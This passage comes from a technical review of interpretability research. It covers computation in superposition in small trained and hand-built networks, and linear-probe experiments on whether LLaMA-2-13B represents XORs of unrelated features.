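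This is the closest the study comes to showing a network compute more functions than it has neurons, since 70 neurons carry usable information about 125 ANDs. The evidence is weaker because the decoder is nonlinear and does some of the computing itself: it requires every neuron in a code to pass a threshold, which is an AND. It is also weaker because the active inputs all lie within eight places of one another, so finding the right neighbourhood already rules out most of the 125 runs. Adler and colleagues don't report applying the same decoder to random weights, which would have shown how much these two factors help.

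### Two ways to match names

The second study, a forum post titled *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* and credited to Rick and Kyle, shows how a network can recognise a list of pairs without computing an AND for each. The pairs are the first and last names of eight famous athletes. Each input combines one first name and one last name from the list, and each name has its own input unit. The network should output yes for "Babe Ruth" and no for "Babe Jordan".

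No threshold on a linear function of the inputs can do this, for the same reason that none can compute XOR, so some nonlinearity is necessary. The remaining question is how much.

Rick and Kyle first designed a solution by hand with six neurons. Each athlete has a three-digit binary code, and each digit has two neurons, one for the athletes with a 1 and one for those with a 0. Each neuron covers four athletes, and each athlete's first and last names both connect to the same three neurons. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1, a neuron fires only if it covers both names. The output adds up the six neurons and subtracts 2.5, and a positive result means the two names belong to the same athlete.

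The second design came from looking at a trained network. Each first name gets a score and its matching last name gets the opposite score, for example Babe +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, Michael +3 and Jordan −3. Two neurons compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), where t is the sum of the two scores. Their outputs sum to |t|, which is zero only when the names match.

| Input | Additive: neurons firing | Additive: output | Subtractive: t | Subtractive: \|t\| |
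|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Babe Jordan | none | −2.5 | −2 | 2 |

The additive design needs 2·log₂ n neurons for n athletes, so 12 are enough for 64. The subtractive design needs only two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no first or last name appears in more than one pair. Repeated names can force mistakes. If the list contained Michael Phelps and Barbara Jordan as well as Michael Jordan, Phelps would need the same score as Jordan, and Barbara the same score as Michael, so the network would wrongly accept Barbara Phelps.

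When Rick and Kyle trained a six-neuron network on the eight names, it used both methods. A couple of neurons worked additively, and others formed pairs that pushed the output towards "no" whenever the scores didn't cancel. Rick and Kyle describe only one network, so it's hard to know how typical this mixture is.

They also trained networks with just two neurons, using leaky ReLUs, which let through a small fraction of negative inputs. Training reliably found the subtractive solution if the scores started negative. From other starting points, avoiding getting stuck required something extra, such as noise from small training batches. Adding noise of about 10% of each parameter's size lowered accuracy, but further training restored it.

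The two-neuron network computes one nonlinear function, the size of the mismatch, rather than eight or eight hundred separate ANDs. Both neurons output zero for every famous name, so no readout could recover which athlete it was. A language model that has to retrieve the athlete's sport therefore couldn't use this layer alone. The network also doesn't conflict with Adler and Shavit's lower bound on neurons, which applies when each AND has to be available separately.

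The additive layer keeps the athlete's identity, since each famous name activates a different set of three neurons, but it computes the separate ANDs only loosely. The average activation of an athlete's three neurons is 1 for the right name but can be 2/3 for a wrong one. No weighted sum of the six neurons, with or without a constant, brings the largest error below 1/3, whereas a weighted sum of the inputs, without any neurons, can keep every error within 1/4.

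A network that recognises a long list of pairs with few neurons may have found a low-dimensional shortcut, in which a few weighted sums of the inputs determine the answer for the whole list. Showing that it computes many functions requires checking that its hidden layer distinguishes the pairs.

### Do the formula tasks allow the same shortcut?

For the eight-clause formula, the exact two-neuron trick works only on some examples. If exactly two of the 16 inputs are on, their scores cancel if and only if the two inputs form a clause. But the examples had between two and six inputs on, and an input that is on without its partner leaves its score in the total. With x₃, x₁₁ and x₉ on, the answer is yes because x₃ and x₁₁ form a clause, but the total is x₉'s score instead of zero.

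A looser version of this explanation is still possible. If n inputs are on and u of them lack their partner, the number of complete clauses is (n − u)/2. The answer therefore depends on two totals, and a network could estimate u without identifying any clause. A neuron whose weights have opposite signs on the two inputs of each clause responds only to unpaired inputs, and the average response of several such neurons, with the signs arranged differently, tends to grow with u. The neurons with negative output weights in Adler and colleagues' network look like this. Their network seems to combine additive and subtractive neurons, much as the six-neuron name matcher does.

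Recovering the formula from the weights also doesn't show which method the network uses. The recovery uses absolute values, which are the same for a score and its opposite, so it would find the right pairs even in a network with several sets of cancelling scores and no AND codes.

Cancellation also matters with four-input clauses. Adler and colleagues tracked a network with 32 neurons and four clauses during training. The all-positive codes had stopped growing by the second epoch, when the network was still doing little better than guessing. The error disappeared only later, as a different pattern spread among the neurons with negative output weights. In one example of this pattern, the four inputs of a clause have weights −1, −1, −1 and +2 and the bias is +1, so the total is zero when all four inputs are on. If the input with weight +2 is on and one of the others is off, the neuron fires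 and pushes the output towards "no". In the consecutive-inputs task, by contrast, the positive codes alone gave about 93% accuracy on the yes-or-no question, so how much each kind of code contributes varies with the task.

Small formulas also let a network use an easier cue, the number of relevant inputs that are on. With two clauses that share no inputs, only eight of the 32 inputs matter. Answering yes whenever at least four of those eight are on needs no hidden neurons and would be right about 87% of the time, if the extra active inputs are chosen uniformly.

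Large formulas have a different problem, because they can contain more clauses than the number of functions the network needs to compute. Adler and colleagues mention that networks trained on two-input clauses can handle many more clauses than those trained on four-input ones, though they give no figures. A formula containing all 120 pairs of 16 inputs would be true whenever at least two inputs were on, so the network would only need to compare the sum of the inputs with a threshold. Formulas with fewer clauses can also simplify. For example, (a AND c) OR (a AND d) OR (b AND c) OR (b AND d) is equivalent to (a OR b) AND (c OR d). A network that learned more two-input clauses than it had neurons would be good evidence of computation in superposition only if the formula had no such simplification.

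Shortcuts are harder when a network must compute several formulas at once. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 neurons to compute two, three or four formulas over the same 32 inputs, where each formula had eight four-input clauses. With two formulas, both answers were right on 97.3% of test inputs, and with three, all were right on 95.1%. Most neurons in the codes served mainly one formula, so clauses shared neurons much more within a formula than between formulas. With four formulas, there were as many clauses as neurons, and the error rate rose to about a third.

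## Networks trained on sparse continuous inputs

A network that must output a separate value for every input can't rely on a single summary, such as a count of active inputs. Several studies between 2022 and 2026 trained networks on such tasks with continuous rather than Boolean inputs. Some of these networks shared neurons among many inputs, while others dedicated each neuron to one input and ignored the remaining inputs. In the one comparison that varied only the loss, the choice of loss determined which of these two solutions training found.

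### The absolute-value network

The earliest example comes from Elhage and colleagues, whose network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. Each input was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. The network had 40 hidden neurons and computed

h = ReLU(W₁x),  y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

The network has no skip connection, so computing one absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. With 40 neurons, the naive solution of giving each input its own pair covers only 20 of the 100 inputs. Training found exactly this arrangement in a smaller version with three inputs and six neurons.

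Each neuron represented a single feature when the inputs were dense, but when they were sparse enough, features shared neurons and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons represented a single feature and others were shared. The loss weighted the squared error on feature i by 0.8ⁱ, and the most heavily weighted features tended to keep dedicated neurons. Many of the other neurons had one large input weight and several smaller ones.

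Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of one network and found a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. In their example, a neuron has input weights 2 and −½ from x₁ and x₂, and output weights ½ and 2 to y₁ and y₂. If only x₂ is on, with value −1, the neuron outputs ½. This adds 1 to y₂, as it should, and just ¼ to y₁. If only x₁ is on, with value 1, the neuron outputs 2. This correctly adds 1 to y₁ but also adds 4 to y₂, which should be 0.

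A second neuron corrects this by adding a large negative amount to y₂ whenever x₁ is positive. The sum for y₂ then becomes negative, and the output ReLU turns it into 0. Because an absolute value is never negative, the network can tolerate large errors if they are negative. However, y₂ will usually be wrong when both inputs are on, which is rare if the inputs are sparse.

It's hard to say how much the network gained from sharing neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that losses at different sparsities aren't comparable, since they measure performance on different tasks. Comparing the network with the naive solution at a single sparsity would avoid this problem, but they don't report that comparison. The weighting also leaves little to gain, because the features after the first 20 carry only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the total weight. The experiment shows that training can produce shared neurons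 that compute something nonlinear, but it doesn't show how many functions they compute or how accurately.

### A hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to give a clearer answer. They wanted a network with more functions than neurons to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Theirs had 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and its target for each input was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix placed the inputs along 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, a skip connection carried them past the neurons, and the matrix's transpose read out the result. The output had no ReLU, and the loss was squared error.

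The naive solution computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50. An active input is positive half the time, and the mean square of a positive input is 1/3, so the average loss per active input across all features is ½ × ½ × ⅓ = 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs almost identically.

Braun and colleagues suspected that this solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they introduced a separate term, "compressed computation".

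The advantage came from the unintended linear term that Bhagat and colleagues identified in the targets, which the skip connection introduces. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, so reading the inputs back gives x − Mx instead of x, where M is a matrix of small overlaps. The neurons must therefore supply ReLU(x) + Mx to reach the target. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain 50-neuron network on ReLU(x) + Mx and got the same behaviour. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network first trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without M. When they varied the size of a random M, the loss fell as M's entries grew to about 0.03 and rose beyond that.

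Shi and colleagues note that these are single runs without error bars. But the results agree with one another, and there is a mathematical reason to expect them.

### Why squared error does not reward sharing

The rank limit for the fourteen-neuron AND layer also applies here. Without biases, a 100-by-100 matrix describes how each output responds to a single positive input, and for the clean ReLU task this matrix should be the identity. With 50 neurons, its rank is at most 50, so its total squared error is at least 50, which equals the error of the naive solution. Therefore, no choice of weights can bring the loss on single active inputs below 0.083.

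A solution that shares neurons can at best match the naive solution's squared error, for example by giving every output half the correct response and spreading the remaining error over the other outputs. When several inputs are active, shared neurons also cause interference, which the naive solution avoids. Squared error therefore favors the naive solution.

The mixing term replaces the identity with I + M, which stretches the input along some directions and shrinks it along others. The network can use its 50 neurons for the stretched directions and ignore the shrunken ones with little increase in loss. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the lower limit on the loss falls from 0.083 to roughly 0.05, which is consistent with the network's loss of 0.06.

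This account fits what Bhagat and colleagues found in the weights. The neurons read and write mostly within the 50-dimensional space spanned by the directions that M stretches most. The researchers also set the weights by hand, by factoring M into two smaller matrices. This hand-built network beat the naive solution over a range of sizes of M, but by less than the trained network did. The researchers say they haven't fully reverse-engineered the trained solution.

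### Raising the exponent

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the skip connection, so the target became exactly ReLU(x), and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. They reasoned that a higher exponent penalizes large errors more, so training should favor computing every feature approximately over computing half of them perfectly. The network had 50 neurons, no biases and a linear output. Each of the 100 inputs was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average.

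We can check this reasoning with a small calculation. Let one input equal 1, and suppose that a shared network outputs s in the right place, where it should output 1. By the interference floor for 100 functions and 50 neurons, the typical unwanted response on each of the other 99 outputs is at least s/√99, or about 0.1s. If all the unwanted responses are that size, the errors raised to the power q add up to

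(1 − s)^q + 99 · (s/√99)^q.

For the naive solution, the total is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, so it averages 0.5 for every q. The table uses the value of s that makes the shared network's total smallest:

| Exponent q | Best s | Shared network | Naive solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.0056 | 0.5 |

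With an exponent of 2, the two solutions have equal loss, and with a higher exponent, sharing has the lower loss. When errors are raised to the fourth power, 99 errors of about 0.08 add up to less than 0.005, while a single error of 1 still contributes 1.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same threshold in training. For each feature, they measured the mean squared error on its own output when the feature was positive. They then divided the standard deviation of these errors across features by their mean. This ratio is 1 if a network handles half the features perfectly and outputs 0 for the rest. It was 0.999 at exponent 2. At exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, so the network treated all the features about equally. Results from ten random seeds differed by at most 0.003.

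The trained network also undershoots by about the predicted amount. At exponent 4, its response to a positive input has an average slope of 0.81, compared with 0.82 in the calculation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give the same explanation for the undershoot, which is that a weaker response on the active output also reduces leakage into the much more numerous inactive outputs.

The trained network has a much lower fourth-power loss than the alternatives. The naive solution's loss is about 28 times as high, or 26 times with a constant offset added to the outputs it ignores. A random network's loss is 56 times as high, about the same as that of a network that always outputs 0. The calculation predicted an even larger advantage for sharing, but it assumed one active input and equal leakage into every other output.

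The result doesn't hold for squared error. With s = 0.81, the formula for q = 2 gives 0.69, which is worse than the naive 0.5. Borobia and colleagues retrained both kinds of network with each input active 1% of the time. They measured a mean squared error of 0.00119 with the fourth-power loss and 0.00083 with the squared loss, so the shared solution was 43% worse by this measure. The spread statistic doesn't capture this difference because it only covers outputs whose own input is positive, and most of the squared error comes from leakage into outputs that should be 0.

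So the network approximates all 100 ReLUs, with small errors nearly everywhere. Whether that is better than computing 50 of them exactly depends on how the outputs are used.

### The code the network learns

Each input connects to the 5 to 7 neurons in its codeword with large positive weights, averaging 0.34, and to the other neurons with small negative weights, averaging −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

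This arrangement produces a ReLU. When an input is positive, the neurons in its codeword fire, and the small negative weights keep the other neurons off. When the input is negative, those neurons are off and each of the others receives only a very small positive signal, so every output stays close to 0.

The readout must identify the active codeword even though codewords share neurons. An average codeword has 5.5 neurons, each of which also belongs to about ten other codewords, so it has about 54 overlaps with the codewords of the 99 other inputs, or roughly half a shared neuron for each. The readout weights are nearly proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the standard best linear inverse when no exact one exists. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.996.

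To check that the codeword identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the hidden-layer activations that one input produced and moved them onto the neurons in another input's codeword. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, and the largest output was always the one for the input whose codeword received the activations. This shows that the network identifies inputs by which neurons are active rather than by how strongly each one fires, but the test covers only one active input at a time.

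They then rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse readout. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. "Three numbers" understates the description somewhat, since the codewords specify which of 5,000 weights are large. But the particular codewords turned out to matter little. Designed codewords of five neurons gave these losses, relative to the trained network:

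| Designed code | Loss |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Every neuron in equally many codewords | 1.67 |
| Random, then adjusted to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Equally many codewords per neuron, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

The important properties are therefore small overlaps and an even load on the neurons. Counting pairs of neurons may explain why five neurons per codeword works well. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and a hundred codewords of five neurons contain 1,000, so it's possible for no two codewords to share more than one neuron. With six neurons per codeword, the codewords contain 1,500 pairs, which is more than 1,225, so some codewords must share at least two neurons.

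The differences among the large input weights are only partly explained. They are useful, since letting each input weight vary freely lowers the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times the trained network's. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so compensating for unequal numbers of codewords can't be the whole reason.

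The match with the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues is only partial, because their theory is about ANDs of Boolean inputs. The theory also guarantees a small error on every sparse input, but Shi and colleagues add that the resemblance and the low loss do not establish this guarantee for the trained network.

### Replication, controls and other sizes

The three compressed-ReLU studies share a senior author, so Borobia and colleagues provide a useful check from a separate group. They trained 400 small networks, with widths from 50 to 400 and two or four inputs per neuron. The contrast between the two losses appeared at every width.

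One of their tests sets a few inputs to 1 and the rest to 0, then checks whether the outputs above 1/2 match exactly the active inputs. With a single active input, the 50-neuron network trained on squared error succeeded only 49% of the time, as we'd expect if it handles half of the inputs. The network trained on the fourth power of the error was always right with three active inputs and right 84% of the time with four. A random set of directions with a linear readout was right 70% of the time with three.

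Random codes are therefore already fairly good. But this test uses only nonnegative inputs, for which ReLU(x) = x, so it measures how well the layer stores the inputs and provides little evidence about whether the layer computes anything.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many inputs can be active before some input becomes impossible to identify with any linear threshold on the neurons' weighted sums. In 50-neuron networks, the limit averaged 4.5 after fourth-power training and 3.2 with random weights. In 400-neuron networks, it averaged 10.5 and 8.9. Training helped at every width, but its relative advantage fell from 42% to 18%. Borobia and colleagues didn't train the widest networks for more steps than the others, so they can't tell whether the advantage shrinks with width or the wide networks needed more training.

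A more direct control would freeze random input weights, train a new readout on the fourth-power loss, and compare the final loss with that of the fully trained network. The random network with 56 times the trained loss can't serve as this control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't describe refitting its readout. Newgas ran this control for the AND task and found that the random layer did almost as well as the trained one. One guess is that a random layer could do worse here, because the results for designed codes show that overlaps matter.

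Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried inputs that were themselves in superposition. When they placed the 100 inputs along random directions in a 50-dimensional space, the spread of errors rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below the naive solution's value. With 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the spread was 0.06. They present these results only as indications, because they checked how evenly the errors were spread but didn't look for codewords.

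### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

Similar codewords appeared in a network with a different target and loss. In the forum post *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small ReLU network to identify the active tokens in a vocabulary. On each example, k random tokens are active, each with a random positive weight, and the network receives the weighted sum of their embeddings. The network is trained to output probability 1/k for each active token and 0 for all others, regardless of the input weights. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions that carry the input.

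A Bloom filter is a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It assigns each item a few positions in a list of bits, called the item's hash, and switches on the bits at those positions when the item is added. To check an item, it tests whether all of that item's bits are on. This test never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because other items have switched on all the same bits.

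Gibson's construction uses ReLUs to remove the tokens' weights and keep only which positions they cover. Suppose each token has three of nine positions. Token A has positions 1, 4 and 6 with weight 0.7, and token B has positions 2, 4 and 9 with weight 1.2. The weights add at position 4, which both tokens cover, so the five covered positions have values between 0.7 and 1.9. The skip connection carries each value v forward, and a neuron subtracts ReLU(v − 0.5), which reduces every value above 0.5 to 0.5. All five positions then have the same value, so the layer shows only which positions A and B cover.

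Each token's score is the sum over its own positions:

| Token | Positions | Positions covered | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 6 | 3 | yes |
| B | 2, 4, 9 | 3 | yes |
| C | 1, 2, 9 | 3 | no |
| D | 1, 2, 7 | 2 | no |

The output function is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and can magnify small differences in score. With a large enough scale, A, B and the false positive C get nearly equal probabilities, and D gets very little.

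The trained network's weights are consistent with this construction. The weights from tokens to neurons and those from neurons back to tokens each fall into two groups. The positions of the large positive values in the first matrix exactly match those of the negative values in the second, as the construction requires. On the inputs Gibson examined, the values at the covered positions varied widely before the hidden layer and were nearly equal after it.

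The network's mistakes also fit this explanation. On most random sets of tokens, it divided nearly all the probability evenly among the active ones. On rare sets, an extra token received about the same share, and in the case Gibson examined, the active tokens covered that token's whole hash. Other tokens with all but one position covered received smaller, similar shares. Interference therefore works differently here, and the network does best when the active tokens' hashes overlap, because they then cover fewer positions and are less likely to cover another token's hash by accident.

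This pattern of mistakes fits the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the network's probabilities from the target, which penalizes a missed token much more than an occasional false positive. With ten active tokens, sharing the probability equally with one extra token gives a loss of ln(11/10), about 0.1. Giving one of the active tokens a probability of one in a million, and dividing the rest equally among the other nine, gives a loss of about 1.1. The loss grows without limit as an active token's probability approaches zero. The naive solution of ignoring most of the vocabulary would therefore do very badly.

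Gibson doesn't claim a complete explanation. The large weights vary in size, whereas the construction uses a single value. The gap between a complete match and one with a missing position is large enough to explain why false positives are rare. But the main contributions to each active token's score add up to totals that vary too much to explain how evenly the network divides the probability, so something else must be equalising the scores. The post also has no control with random weights, so we don't know how much of the performance depends on training the hash pattern itself.

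### Output, loss and target

| Task | Output | Loss | Solution found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | ReLU | squared, weighted by feature | shared when inputs are sparse |
| ReLU plus mixing term | linear | squared | shared, with the advantage due to mixing |
| ReLU | linear | squared | naive |
| ReLU | linear | exponents from 2.5 to 8 | shared |
| Which tokens are active | softmax | KL divergence | shared |

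No single experiment varied all three of the output, the loss and the target, and the networks also differ in size, sparsity and biases, so any general rule is an inference. Only two comparisons are controlled, one in which Bhagat and colleagues changed the mixing term and one in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the exponent.

The most likely explanation is that the naive result in the third row depends on combining a linear output with squared error. The rank limit then applies to the final answers, and the loss penalizes every small error that sharing causes. Changing the loss reduces the penalty for small errors. The reweighted loss in the AND task probably worked similarly.

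A nonlinear output should work too, because it can remove errors after the linear readout. Suppose we add an output ReLU to the 50-neuron network and give each of the 100 inputs a different codeword of five neurons. Each output adds up the neurons in its own codeword and subtracts a large multiple of all the other neurons. When one positive input is active, every wrong output has a negative sum, which the ReLU sets to 0, and the correct output is exact with the right scale. Without the output ReLU, the network's loss could not fall below 0.083. Two active inputs would suppress each other's outputs, so this design only works well when inputs are very sparse.

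Training the compressed-ReLU network on squared error with an output ReLU would be a good test of this explanation. If it is right, the network should learn to share neurons once the inputs are sparse enough, without a higher exponent or a mixing term.

It's unclear which of these cases is closest to a language model. An MLP layer in a transformer has a linear output, but later layers apply further nonlinear functions to it, and the model's final loss is a log loss on probabilities, like Gibson's. We therefore can't tell from the toy networks whether language models share neurons, and Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

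## Linear probes for the XOR of unrelated features in language models

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, or of the functions it computes from them. One way to look for unexpected computation is to test whether a linear probe can recover the XOR of two unrelated features. In January 2024, Marks ran this test on LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter language model, expecting the probes to fail. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that they recovered the XOR for every pair of features tried.

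The claim under test is that whenever a model linearly represents two features a and b, it also linearly represents a XOR b, even if the XOR has no evident use in the model. Here "linearly represents" means only that some linear probe can classify the feature accurately.

### The dispute behind the experiment

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examined contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's representation of truth without labelled examples. To apply CCS to movie reviews, the experimenter makes two copies of each review, one calling the sentiment positive and the other negative, and records the model's activations on both. The experimenter then subtracts the mean activation of the "positive" copies from each "positive" copy's activations, and does the same for the "negative" copies, which removes the direct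 signal of which word the text contains. Finally, the experimenter trains a linear probe to give the two copies of each review probabilities that add up to 1.

Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each text at random. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the method's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the probes instead separated texts with "Banana" from texts with "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

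This is already an XOR result, because to pass the consistency test, such a probe has to give a high output for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and a low output for the other two combinations. If each word only added its own vector to the activations, the positive and negative copies of a text would be identical after the means were subtracted. The probe would then give both copies the same output, and its averaged prediction would be 1/2 for every text.

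Marks doubted in a comment thread that a linear probe could do this. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that subtracting the means removes the positive/negative feature but leaves its XOR with banana/shed, and that unpublished plots of the activations showed this. Shah made the claim only for the case in the paper, but guessed that models often compute XORs in other settings too. Marks generalised the claim to arbitrary features, thought that version was absurd, and set out to refute it.

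### Why the XOR does not come free

If a model represents features a and b, a linear probe that uses only those two values can read their AND and OR, but not their XOR. The four combinations of a and b form the corners of a square, and the probe divides the square with a straight line. XOR is true at (1,0) and (0,1), which are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two corners.

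To make the XOR readable, the model has to move the corners out of the plane, for example by raising (1,0) and (0,1) along a third direction. That takes a nonlinear step. (Even AND comes free only if the activations cluster tightly around the corners. One reader of the post pointed out that if the points fill the square evenly, no line can separate the quarter where both values exceed 1/2.)

The best line gets three corners right, so a linear rule on a and b alone can reach at most 75% accuracy when the four combinations are equally common. Variation in the activations that is unrelated to a and b doesn't raise this limit. Suppose each activation is a background vector, distributed identically for all four combinations, plus a fixed vector if a is true and another if b is true. For any given background vector, the four combinations form a parallelogram, and a linear probe gets at most three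 of its corners right. A score reliably above 75% on balanced data therefore means that the effects of a and b on the activations are not additive.

A fitted probe can fall well short of 75%. Marks used logistic regression, which minimises log loss. With balanced data, neither a nor b alone helps predict the XOR, so if their effects only add, the best fit gives both zero weight and does no better than chance. On a synthetic XOR task, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports a score of 0.501 for a linear probe and 1.000 for a quadratic one.

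### The tests on LLaMA-2-13B

Marks took the statements from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). He used 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", some true and some false, and the negation of each, which contains "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The probes take as input the 5,120 activations in layer 14 at the full stop that ends each statement.

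This gives three features: whether the statement starts with "Alice:", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. In another version, "Alice" or "Bob" came at the end, and the probe used the activations at the name. Other inputs consisted of text generated by a language model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

| Pair of features | Meaning of the XOR |
|---|---|
| Starts with "Alice:"; contains "not" | None apparent |
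| Starts with "Alice:"; is true | None apparent |
| Contains "not"; is true | Whether the city is in the named country |
| Contains "true"; contains "banana" | None apparent |

Marks trained linear probes for the XOR on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. The probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case examined.

Marks also repeated the mean subtraction from the CCS experiments, centring the negated and unnegated statements separately. After this, a linear probe could no longer identify which statements contained "not", but probes could still read the XOR of "not" with "Alice:" and the XOR of "not" with truth. This supports Shah's account of how the banana/shed probes worked despite the normalisation.

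The pairs differ in how well they test the claim. The XOR of "not" and truth is useful because, to judge "Paris is not in France", a model needs to know whether Paris is in France and then reverse the answer. Shah argued in the comments that XORs with "not" might be useful more generally, because they capture what "not" does to a sentence. Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis and gave the XOR of "true" and "banana" as the clearer example of a useless XOR.

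### Only held-out accuracy counts

The training set had about 2,400 statements, each with 5,120 activations. When there are fewer activation vectors than dimensions, the vectors are nearly always linearly independent. If they are, then for any labelling of the statements, some weighted sum of the activations matches it exactly. A probe could therefore fit even random labels perfectly, so its training accuracy would not be evidence about the model.

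Having somewhat more examples than dimensions doesn't fix this. By Cover's counting theorem, most labellings of points in general position are linearly separable until there are about twice as many points as dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, that is about 10,000 training examples.

The held-out scores avoid this problem. The test set had about 600 statements, so the standard error at 75% accuracy is just under two percentage points. Sampling error could not raise a probe's score from 75% to nearly 100%.

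Some of the post's other scores were far below 50%, which looked suspicious because a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%. Commenters asked how a probe could do worse, and Marks traced the problem to the way the data were split. The full dataset is balanced, so a word such as "India" has no overall correlation with truth, and any accidental correlation in the training set is reversed in the test set. Suppose "India" appears in five true and five false statements, and the training set happens to include all five true ones and three of the false ones. A probe may learn that "India" indicates a true statement, but the two statements left for the test set are both false.

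The negations probably made this much worse. Each statement has the same city and country as its negation but the opposite truth value, and about 80% of test statements had their counterpart in the training set. A probe that memorised cities and countries would get all of those wrong.

An error of this kind lowers held-out scores, so it can't explain the nearly perfect ones. But it means the training and test sets were not independent, so low scores are unreliable. One commenter suggested sampling both sets with replacement. Marks instead ran a larger test with 10,000 inputs. Each input was a piece of generated text followed by either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". Marks treated this test mainly as a check that scores far below 50% don't occur with more data.

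### The control with shuffled weights

To test whether the XOR depends on training, Marks shuffled LLaMA-2-13B's weights by permuting each weight matrix along its last dimension. This destroys what the model has learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not" in the shuffled network, which isn't surprising, since each token still has the same embedding every time it appears. But the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy.

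This contrasts with the AND task, where Newgas found that a frozen random layer did almost as well as a trained one. If the result holds up, readable XORs in LLaMA-2-13B depend on training, not just on the network's size and shape.

But the control has two weaknesses. The XOR of "Alice:" and "not" has opposite values for a statement and its negation, just as truth does, so the flawed split could have lowered the shuffled network's score on the XOR too. The run with 10,000 inputs largely avoids this problem, but its probe for "true" did badly on the shuffled network, perhaps because that word is the second-last token and the probe reads the last one. A failure to find the XOR means little if one of its inputs is hardly readable. Marks thought a better test would use features that don't depend on single tokens but are still clearly readable, which is hard to arrange in a network with shuffled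 weights.

### How strong the XOR directions are

A probe can read the XOR with near-perfect accuracy even if the XOR isn't prominent in the activations. Marks used principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The feature "not" lay along the first component and "Alice:" along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards.

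We can also gauge strength by training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. Suppose a probe for truth is trained only on Alice statements. In these, the XOR of truth and "Alice:" is the opposite of truth, so the probe can use either direction. If the two directions were equally strong, it would use both equally. On Bob statements, where the XOR matches truth, the two contributions would cancel and accuracy would fall to 50%. Marks found that such a probe worked well on Bob statements, so the XOR must be much weaker than truth.

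The same probe transferred much less well from unnegated to negated statements, which suggests that the XOR of truth and "not" is strong.

In the toy AND network, an XOR was also harder to read than its inputs. Newgas calculated the readout weights for both in terms of the four classes of neurons, and the XOR's weights are about 2.4 times as large overall. Ordinary regularisation penalises large weights, so it would favour a single input over the XOR when both fit the training data.

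### Weaker results in other models

A commenter on Marks's post tried to reproduce the finding with a different model and dataset. The model was an unnamed internal one, and the dataset was 100,000 Amazon product reviews, each preceded by "Alice" or "Bob". The features were the name and whether the review was positive. Probes for each feature reached more than 90% accuracy, but accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and reached at most about 75%.

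That is no better than the baseline, so it is no evidence for a readable XOR. It doesn't rule out a weak one, since logistic regression may score well below 75% when the effects of the two features only add. The commenter reported low confidence in the result and planned more runs. Still, a probe is much less likely to overfit with 100,000 examples than with Marks's 2,400. Product reviews also vary far more than statements about cities, which could hide a weak XOR direction.

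Another group tested Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model with many saved training checkpoints. Their probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. Because this is the only reported success among many combinations of layer and checkpoint, we would want to see it repeated on new data.

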